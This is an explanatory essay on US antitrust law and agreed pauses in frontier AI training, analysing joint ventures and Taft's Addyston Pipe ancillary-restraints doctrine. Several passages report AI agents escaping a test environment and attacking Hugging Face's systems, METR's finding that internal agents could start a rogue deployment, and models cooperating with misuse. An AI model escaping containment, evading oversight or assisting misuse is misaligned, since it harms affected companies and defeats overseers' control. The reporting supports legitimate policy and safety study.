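# Could a joint venture make a frontier AI training pause lawful? Ancillary restraints in antitrust law

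## What a training pause is in antitrust law, and why a joint venture might matter

A training pause is a period in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) stops training new models or keeps training below a set size. A developer may choose to pause on its own. When competing developers agree to pause together, their agreement falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 American statute against agreements in restraint of trade. A court may condemn such an agreement without considering why the companies made it. Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that belongs to a joint venture, a collaboration in which companies combine resources to make or do something real, if the venture reasonably needs the restriction. Whether a pause could qualify became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and one of them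 asked for relief from antitrust law.

### Frontier models and the wish to slow down

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer creates it in a training run, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the successful attempts. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, so a cap on computing power, a delay before the next run and a duty to stop partway through would all hold back capability. Each of these is a training limit if competitors agree on it.

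Few companies work at this scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed regulation that would cover only developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An agreement among a handful of such companies could slow all frontier AI development, which makes it attractive as a safety measure but also a serious concern as a restraint of trade.

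People who want to slow AI development fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, and misalignment, a gap between what a system does and what its developers intended. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that researchers worry most about the two in combination, because an unnoticed flaw could pass from one generation of models to the next while the generations arrive faster than people can examine them. In a July 2026 example of misalignment, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

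Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why a developer that takes these fears seriously is still unlikely to stop on its own. Suppose that four developers would all rather slow down together than race. Each still wins customers if it continues while the others stop, and loses customers if it stops while the others continue. So all four keep racing, though none of them wanted to. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes a precedent in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). An open letter in 2023 asked all developers to halt their largest training runs for six months. It gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

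Companies have since slowed down alone, though briefly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of a training run, by at least six weeks (reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Amodei argues for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. A company that waited that long while its rivals kept training would probably fall behind the frontier.

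### Section 1 and the three ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any commercial contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that two or more separate parties made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Courts decide what is unreasonable in one of three ways.

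Under the per se rule, the harshest standard, a court condemns certain kinds of agreements between competitors without examining their effects or the reasons for them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), for example, oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the resulting price was reasonable.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means they examine the facts to decide whether an agreement harms competition and consider its justifications. In *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. United States* (1918), the Court looked closely at how a grain exchange worked before upholding a rule that fixed the price of certain trades outside exchange hours. The Court set out the modern three-step test in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). First, the plaintiff must show substantial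 harm to competition in a defined market. If it does, the defendants must show that the agreement benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way.

The "quick look" falls between the two. A court uses it when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an agreement is likely to hurt customers. The plaintiff may then skip the long market study, and the defendants have to justify the agreement at once. In the usual example, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a college sports association's cap on televised football games without an elaborate market study, though it did hear the association's reasons.

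The choice among these methods may decide a case about an agreed pause, and Holland & Knight expect it to. Under the per se rule, four developers could bring overwhelming evidence that their next models would be dangerous and still lose, because the evidence would be irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to define a market and prove harm in it. Private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages, three times their loss, so a company's lawyers will want to know beforehand which method a court would use.

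### Why an agreed pause looks like an output restriction

Competitors restrict output when they agree to limit what they produce, develop or make available. Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to such agreements because, in the words of *NCAA*, "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". An agreed training pause closely fits this description. If four developers promised one another to start no training run above a certain size for six months, their customers would wait longer for better models. Each developer would have less fear that a rival would make its current model obsolete, and so less reason to cut the price. All four would save the cost of the runs they would otherwise have had to match. A cartel that wanted only to protect its profits would have the same effects, so a judge could not distinguish the pause from a cartel by the promise alone.

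Amodei and others prefer the term "pacing", meaning that training continues at a slower rate. Pacing still raises an antitrust problem. Holland & Knight describe an output restriction as an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production, and a slower schedule for better models affects at least quality and pace.

A training pause differs from the classic cartel that keeps goods off the market, because it restricts an input and leaves every company free to sell as much of its existing models as customers will buy. But Felstead's account of output restrictions includes limits on development, and much of the competition between AI companies is over who develops the better model first. An agreement to suspend that competition removes something customers value, even if no existing product becomes scarcer.

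The better reply is that AI's risks are unusual. Felstead concedes that they are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, and that a court might therefore treat a monitored pause, triggered by test results, more leniently than an ordinary output cap. He does not think a company's general counsel could rely on this. The company would risk years of litigation in the hope that a judge would make an exception, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

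The antitrust risk also depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company remains free to ignore the result, but a serious risk of per se condemnation if the companies bind themselves by a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor carry an intermediate risk, because one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

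The legally safer version of a pause is less likely to work. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Companies would also want verification and some penalty for cheating. Written terms on these points would make the pause more likely to hold, but would also be a plaintiff's best proof of an agreement.

### Why a developer may pause alone

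A Section 1 case requires an agreement. If a developer cancels a training run because its own tests alarmed it, that is a business decision Section 1 does not cover, even if its customers object. The same holds if a second developer reads the news and independently decides to wait. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself, even when each company knows what the others are doing.

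"We will stop" is a unilateral statement, but a conditional promise is harder to classify. A company that says "We will stop if you do" invites its rivals to answer, and if one does, a plaintiff can argue that the exchange amounts to an agreement, even without a signed document. A court would ask whether the companies had committed themselves to a common course or had only expressed similar opinions about what would be good for the world. Several of the public statements made in 2026 are borderline under that test.

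### The calls for a slowdown, June to September 2026

According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated means of pausing on 4 June 2026. Its research institute argued in an essay on recursive self-improvement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It noted that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The offer was therefore conditional on conduct by competitors, which is what makes Section 1 relevant.

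Company employees followed on 28 July with a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development later. As Nolan points out, they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In antitrust terms, this was the most cautious of the summer's appeals, because it was addressed to a government and set no limit on anyone's training.

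On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

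His plan had three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators standing access to its offices and systems, much as bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and it needed no rival's consent. The third step, coordination between governments, is a matter for diplomacy. The second step raises the antitrust problem under Section 1, because companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Holland & Knight say such limits might cover the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

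Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Readers have differed over how much he was asking for. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace, whereas The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes one that would let them agree to such limits. A waiver that covered only discussion would protect the developers' meetings but leave any training limit they agreed on open to antitrust challenge.

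Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the proposal within hours, according to Miller. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and sharing the opinion that development should slow down is not the same as committing to a particular limit. The remark in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) that such same-day agreement among fierce competitors would be called a cartel in any other industry is therefore legally premature.

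Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The following day Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By 18 September four consumers had sued, and the waiver request was meeting resistance in Washington.

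Legislation would be simpler. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, compliance would not be a conspiracy, and Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) moved toward legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable but proposing a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Unless such a law passes, developers that want to bind one another have to work within existing antitrust law.

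### The question and the order of the tests

Holland & Knight write that a court would view an agreement to slow capability development collectively very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But developers might want to fund the research together and also limit their training while it runs. Courts distinguish a naked restraint, which serves no wider productive collaboration, from an ancillary restraint, which is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Only an ancillary restraint avoids the per se rule. The question is whether a training limit can be ancillary to joint research, or whether the research merely makes an agreement look respectable when the companies could not lawfully have made it on its own.

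A lawyer would first ask whether the venture's members still count as separate companies, since a single entity cannot conspire with itself, and whether their collaboration is real or a sham. The next question is whether the limit applies to the venture's own business, where it has more freedom, or to its members' separate training, where the limit must be reasonably necessary. If the limit passes these tests, the lawyer would ask whether greater safety counts as a benefit to competition and whether the companies could have achieved it with a less restrictive alternative. The lawyer would then consider what registration or agency clearance could offer before the companies sign, how they would defend the venture in court, and whether the limit meets EU law's stricter test of necessity.

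## Three model ventures and the training limits they contain

A contract for joint safety research might also limit training, and the companies might think of the two as one project. Their lawyer has to list what the companies will do together and, separately, each thing they promise not to do, because a court could accept the research and still condemn the limit. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. It treats a 2014 federal policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats as a useful model for sharing technical information about AI safety, but cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

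Three invented ventures show how the lists might look. Their figures are all stipulations, not estimates of any real company's plans.

### The common facts and the terms

Four developers together hold 90% of frontier model sales. Without an agreement, they would start ten training runs above 10²⁷ operations in the coming year. That threshold is a hundred times the 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's proposal for regulation, so it covers only very large runs. Developers outside the ventures make the other 10% of sales and can train without limits under the agreement.

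Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that federal guidelines once presumed certain collaborations lawful if the members held 20% of the market or less. The four developers would have been far above that limit, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 anyway.

In the research venture, the developers fund joint safety research and cap their own training while the research runs. In the evaluation body, an independent organisation tests every member's models, and a stop-on-fail rule halts training when a model fails. The rule can be individual, binding only the developer whose model failed, or collective, binding all four developers. In the merged training venture, the developers move all their training runs above the threshold into one jointly owned company but keep selling their existing models separately.

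| | Research venture | Evaluation body | Merged training venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the members pool | 50 researchers and $250 million of computing power each | Access to all their models for testing | All their training runs above 10²⁷ operations |
| What new thing they produce | Joint safety research | Independent test results for every member's models | New frontier models from one company |
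| What they restrict | Starting any run above 10²⁷ operations | Training after a failed test | Separate runs above 10²⁷ operations; the company also schedules six runs instead of ten |
| Whom the restriction binds | All four members | The failing developer (individual rule) or all four members (collective rule) | All four members; the schedule binds the company |
| How long it lasts | Twelve months | Until the agreed safety thresholds are met | As long as the company exists; the schedule covers the coming year |

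### The research venture

The members would combine substantial resources, with 200 researchers and $1 billion of computing power in total. The cap would prevent all ten planned runs, although the members could replace them with runs just below the threshold. The cap is a separate promise, and it would work the same way if the researchers never met. To show that it is reasonably necessary, the members would therefore have to explain why the research needs it.

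Felstead lists pooled computing power and agreed pauses among the ways developers could collaborate on safety. Pooling could allow more intensive testing and help safety work get computing power when chips are scarce. He thinks most of the forms of collaboration he discusses, such as testing one another's models and sharing incident reports, are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. He considers an agreed pause a hard case. The research venture attaches such a pause to work that would probably be uncontroversial without it.

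Developers have done joint safety work without a cap. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, such as helping a simulated user cause harm. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its in-house tests on four of OpenAI's public models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safety filters so that the other could complete its tests, and the two exchanged results before publishing them. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. Anthropic also learned about weaknesses in its own models from OpenAI's results.

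The companies continued to compete throughout. When they published their findings in August, OpenAI (2025) noted that it had since launched a newer model, GPT-5. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, is a more permanent arrangement. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks,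 which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on cyber and biological risks. It says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, though this is its own assessment, not a court's.

Plaintiffs challenging the research venture could cite both examples to argue that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing. The members could reply that neither example is comparable to a billion-dollar research programme. The 2025 tests took a few weeks and covered models that customers were already using, whereas the venture might study the dangers of systems that nobody had yet built. That reply would justify a larger research budget, but it would justify the cap only if the members could also show that new training runs would undermine the research.

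### The evaluation body

The evaluation body closely resembles Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which, when a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. In Felstead's fuller account, the developers also stop deploying similar models and withhold related research. Work resumes only after the dangerous capability has been analysed and precautions are in place.

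An individual stop-on-fail rule stops training only by the developer whose model fails. A collective rule also stops the other members' training, and it is broader than Alaga and Schuett's version because it applies even to members whose models are nothing like the one that failed. If each of the four developers has one run under way and one model fails, customers wait longer for all four models under the collective rule, instead of just the one that failed, even though the other three have not failed a test.

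Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk mainly by what the developers promise and to whom.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing but face public pressure to pause | Little, if there is no express or implied agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with one another to commission tests, give notice of failures and pause | Considerable; a court might apply the per se rule |
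| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own or another developer's model fails | Intermediate; the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation obliges developers to pause | None, because compliance does not violate antitrust law |

The members of the evaluation body could therefore affect their antitrust risk by how they set it up. They have a mutual auditor if each contracts separately with the body, but a pausing agreement if they promise one another to obey a collective rule. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He compares them to competitors in industries where the product can't exist unless they cooperate.

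College football, the subject of *NCAA*, is the standard example of a venture that needs common rules, since teams cannot play one another without them. The comparison with AI is weak because a developer can train and sell a frontier model without a common auditor. The NCAA also lost its case over television, even though the Supreme Court accepted that its members needed some common rules.

An individual rule would be easier to defend than either collective rule, because one company's failed test would not reduce another company's output. But the members would still have agreed on a training limit, and each would know that its rivals had promised to stop under the same conditions.

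Several developers have already let the same outside evaluator assess them, but without a stop-on-fail rule. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began a pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust.

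The terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concern access and disclosure, not training. Companies could redact their confidential information but could not veto the public report. They could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the disclosure of that information. The evaluation body could not offer such an exit, because a developer that expected to fail would take it, so its members would have to commit before they knew the results.

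Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, have since gained deeper access to individual companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not provided the employee-level access that Altman promised.

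Some of this work takes place early enough for a stop-on-fail rule to be useful. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. An evaluator that saw only finished models would be too late to stop the training, though it could still delay a release.

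Access does not give evaluators power over what happens next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A stop-on-fail rule would make the findings decisive, but if competitors agreed on the rule, it would also be a training limit.

Companies usually own the joint ventures they form, but the evaluation body needs to be independent of its members. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier developers should neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. If the evaluation body met these conditions, its members could not cite shared ownership as proof of a real collaboration, and would have to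 rely on the access they provided and the testing they made possible.

Confidentiality is another problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A body that tested all four members' models would probably need a separate team for each. It would also need a way to announce a failed test without revealing how the model worked or when its developer had planned to release it.

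### The merged training venture

This venture pools the most, because one company would carry out all the largest training runs in place of four competing developers. Each member promises not to train above the threshold outside the company, and the company schedules six runs instead of ten. The schedule concerns the company's own business, which is the venture's core activity, while the promise concerns the members' own business, or non-venture activity. Courts treat the two restrictions differently, so the lawyer has to list them separately even if the members adopt both on the same day.

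The merged training venture reduces the number of large runs by 40%, while the research venture's cap stops them all. But the cap ends after twelve months, when all four developers can compete again. Under the merged venture, they stop competing to train the largest models for as long as the company exists. Counting only the lost runs would therefore understate the harm a plaintiff could allege.

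A commitment in OpenAI's charter points towards such a merger. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. Once the two had agreed on terms, their arrangement might be an agreement to restrict output. The charter suggests only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It leaves the terms to later negotiation, so a lawyer assessing the commitment today could not say what the assistance would consist of or how long OpenAI would stop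 competing.

### How the terms of a pause prove the agreement

In all three ventures, the terms that assure each member that the others will keep to the training limits would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire" and names four such terms: commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection.

If members of the research venture sign a promise to start no run above 10²⁷ operations, each can count on its rivals to hold back, but a plaintiff would also have the exact terms of the restraint in writing. Telling the other members of the evaluation body about a failed test allows them to stop in time, but it also creates a record that they stopped because of a competitor's result. Letting an inspector check how members use their chips helps detect cheating, but makes it harder for them to claim that each was acting independently. A penalty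 for leaving early would weaken that claim further.

An agreement is harder to prove when companies have only made public statements. The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 argue that the coordination took place largely in public, through the executives' statements on the day of Amodei's essay. They also cite the July letter from AI company employees, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so they need to show that these statements amounted to a joint commitment. Anyone suing the members of the evaluation body could attach the contract to the complaint as proof of an agreement.

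A written contract is less risky for companies that rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine, because they admit the agreement and defend its terms. They need their own records to show how many researchers each member sent, what the money paid for and how each restriction relates to the work. But a contract that covers the cap in far more detail than the research would help the plaintiff more than the members.

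## Naked and ancillary restraints in Taft's Addyston Pipe opinion

The distinction between naked and ancillary restraints comes from *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.*, an 1898 Sixth Circuit case about cast-iron pipe. William Howard Taft, then a federal appeals judge and later president and chief justice, wrote the opinion eight years after Congress passed the Sherman Act. Lawyers still rely on it, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) cites Taft in a dispute over whether disaster-recovery contractors could agree not to hire one another's workers.

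The case is a useful test for a training limit because the pipe makers had no joint venture, only promises to restrain one another. They argued that unrestrained competition would ruin them.

### How the pipe makers' scheme worked

Six companies in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama made pipe for water and gas works. Their largest customers were cities, which by law had to invite competing bids. In December 1894, the six agreed to divide the country for two years. In "free territory", mainly the north-east, each company could sell as it liked. "Pay territory" covered 36 states and territories to the south and west. A member that sold pipe there paid a "bonus" on each ton into a pool, which the members shared. They also reserved Atlanta for the Anniston company, St. Louis for Howard-Harrison and New Orleans for the Chattanooga company.

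At first the bonus was a fixed sum for each state, usually between $1 and $4 a ton. Prices rose in the reserved cities but not elsewhere, so in May 1895 the members began sending each customer's enquiry to a central board, which set the price the customer would pay. The members then bid secretly for the order, and the one that offered the highest bonus won it. The winner submitted the board's price to the customer, while other members submitted higher bids to make the contest look real. Competition among the members now raised the bonuses they paid one another instead of lowering the price of pipe.

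The members held no auction for a reserved city because they already knew who would win. When St. Louis invited bids for 2,800 tons in February 1896, the association set the price at $24 a ton and the bonus at $6.50. Before the bidding, Howard-Harrison's vice president wrote to the other members, "It will be necessary to have two outside bidders." Two of them bid $24.37 and $24.57. The Chattanooga foundry could have delivered the same pipe for $17 to $18 a ton and still made a profit.

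The pool also paid members for work they did not do. In January 1896, the Chattanooga company told its representative to let other members take an order whenever the bonus went too high. It calculated that if the members shipped 220,000 tons and it supplied none of that tonnage, it might still collect $3.50 to $5 a ton on its 40,000-ton share. That would have been $140,000 to $200,000.

The government learned all this from a stenographer who handed over the association's minutes and letters. The companies accused him of doing it for money but produced no evidence that his copies were inaccurate.

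### How companies with 30% of capacity could set prices

The six companies had about 30% of the country's capacity and argued that this was too little for a monopoly. Taft looked at pay territory instead. The members could make about 220,000 tons a year there, and the other mills 170,500. But 45,500 tons of that rival capacity was in Colorado, Texas and Oregon, too far away to compete with the members, and a 12,000-ton mill in St. Louis had the same president as one of the members. That left 113,000 tons of real competition, so the association controlled about two-thirds of the relevant capacity.

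Mills in free territory could make another 348,000 tons, but they had to pay $2 to $6 a ton more in freight to reach most of pay territory. The association could therefore raise its prices by nearly that much before an eastern mill undercut it. It sometimes misjudged the limit, as in Atlanta, where the Anniston company bid so high that a Philadelphia firm beat it by a dollar a ton. The city rejected all the bids, and Anniston won the second round after cutting its price by $1.25.

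Taft also used Atlanta to show how much the scheme could cost a customer. The Chattanooga foundry could have delivered pipe there at a reasonable profit for $17 to $18 a ton, but the association's rules forbade it to bid less than $24.25, over a third more. Developers with 90% of frontier model sales, as in the three model ventures, could not argue, as the pipe makers did, that their share of the market was small.

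### The common-law rule and the five classes

The companies mainly argued that the Sherman Act reached only agreements that courts would have refused to enforce at common law, the judge-made law that American courts had inherited from England, and that their own agreement would have been enforceable. Taft was willing to decide the case by that test. The common law made unreasonable restraints of trade void, but it did not make them crimes or give anyone a right to damages. The Sherman Act did both, so if the pipe makers' agreement was void at common law, it was now also illegal.

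English judges seem at first to have refused to enforce any promise not to compete. They feared that such a promise would cost a tradesman his livelihood and give the other party a monopoly. But this made it hard to sell a business, since few people would pay full value for a shop if the seller could open another next door. In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), which concerned the sale of a bakehouse, Chief Justice Parker held that a court could enforce the seller's promise not to compete if it covered only particular places or persons and the seller had received adequate payment for it.

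By 1898, courts enforced many such promises. Taft sorted them into five classes.

| Who promises not to compete | What the promise protects |
|---|---|
| The seller of a business or property | The value of what the buyer has bought |
| A partner who leaves a firm | The business that the remaining partners keep |
| A partner who is still in the firm | The firm's business and its claim to the partner's full effort |
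| The buyer of property | The business that the seller has kept |
| A former employee or agent | The employer's confidential knowledge |

In each class on Taft's list, the parties had made a lawful contract for some other purpose, and the promise protected one of them from harm that the other could do by competing. Taft did not claim that the list was complete, but he concluded that a court could enforce a restraint only if it was "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" and necessary to protect the party who received the promise.

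A judge can also use the main contract to measure the restraint. Someone who buys a neighbourhood bakery needs protection from the seller opening a new one on the next street, but not from the seller opening one across the country. A promise that goes further than the buyer's protection requires burdens the seller without helping the buyer, and it tends towards monopoly. Taft held that courts should treat such a promise as void.

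When competitors promise only to restrain one another, there is no main contract against which to measure the restraint. A judge would have to decide how much competition is good for the public, guided only by "the vague and varying opinion of judges". Taft wrote that some courts had "set sail on a sea of doubt" by attempting this, and he refused to do the same.

Lawyers now call such a restraint naked. The Supreme Court used the word in *White Motor Co. v. United States* (1963) for restraints whose only purpose is to stifle competition, though Taft did not use it. Whether a restraint is naked does not depend on its breadth. Courts had enforced promises without any geographical limit when the sale of a large business required them, but in *Chapin v. Brown* the Iowa courts refused to enforce an agreement among the grocers of a single town. The grocers found trading in butter burdensome and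 had agreed to leave it to one specialist dealer. Of all the cases Taft cited, this may be the closest to a training pause, because the grocers agreed to stop an activity and had a reason other than higher prices.

Scholars dispute whether Taft described the common law or remade it, and the opinion contains evidence for both views. Several courts had upheld agreements with no main contract. One English court had let three trunk makers divide England into exclusive districts. The Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for Britain's colonies, had seen nothing unlawful in principle in an agreement among four stevedoring firms to share out the work of the port of Melbourne. Taft dismissed these decisions as mistaken or out of line with later cases. Chief Justice Tindal's English test asked only whether a restraint gave fair protection to one party without interfering with the interests of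 the public, but Taft reasoned that it implied his central requirement, a main contract that needed protecting.

Taft could, however, cite many American decisions against price agreements, including agreements among dealers in coal, beer and salt. In one of these decisions, the Illinois Supreme Court had already come close to his rule. It condemned a schedule of prices set by Chicago stenographers and contrasted it with a business seller's promise not to compete, which may go no further than the buyer's protection reasonably requires. Taft's results therefore had plenty of support, though he made the cases look more consistent than they were. The dispute over his reading of them would make little difference to a case about a training limit, because modern courts apply a version of his rule under the Sherman Act itself.

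### The defence of ruinous competition

The pipe companies' managers swore that they had not meant to raise prices above a reasonable level. They said that without the association, competition would have driven prices far below that level, because a foundry would rather sell at a loss than stop production. They described the bonus as a burden that curbed each member's natural desire to take more than its share of the business. They also said that competition from outside mills kept the association's prices fair.

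Taft held that the agreement was void however reasonable the prices were, and however badly the companies needed to stop one another "from committing financial suicide by ill-advised competition". Accepting the defence would have required him to decide what pipe ought to cost and how much competition the industry could bear.

He also found that the defence failed on the facts. The prices in St. Louis and Atlanta were far above cost, and the companies' letters showed that they knew it. In one, the Chattanooga company wrote that those prices were "entirely out of all reason". The companies had collected sworn statements from customers who thought the prices fair, but the statements all seemed to follow the same model and gave no figures for costs. Taft also condemned the sham bids as a fraud on the cities, which would have made the scheme an unlawful conspiracy whatever the excuse.

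### The Supreme Court's narrower decision

The companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost again in *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States*, decided in December 1899. Justice Rufus Peckham spent most of his opinion on whether Congress had the power to prohibit private contracts. He held that Congress could prohibit a contract that restrained interstate commerce directly, and not as "a mere incident to other and innocent purposes". Peckham used this distinction, which resembles Taft's test, to mark the limits of federal power. He did not adopt Taft's rule that a restraint needs a main contract.

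Peckham also left open whether reasonable prices could ever be a defence, because he agreed with Taft that these prices had been unreasonable. The Court has since held that they are no defence, most firmly in *Socony-Vacuum*. In 1899 the Court changed the Sixth Circuit's order only by limiting the injunction to interstate trade.

Peckham distinguished *Addyston Pipe* from *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), in which the Court had held that the Sherman Act did not reach a monopoly over sugar refining because manufacturing was not commerce. A cap on training restricts the making of models rather than their sale, so a lawyer in 1899 could have argued under *Knight* that the Act did not apply. The Court abandoned the distinction between manufacturing and commerce in *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar Co.* (1948).

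### How the model ventures fit Taft's classes

A partner who is still in the firm most closely resembles a member of a joint venture. When two competitors become partners, they stop competing with each other, but only as a side effect of combining their money and effort. Each can fairly ask the other to promise not to run a rival business during the partnership. Taft thought courts should encourage such promises.

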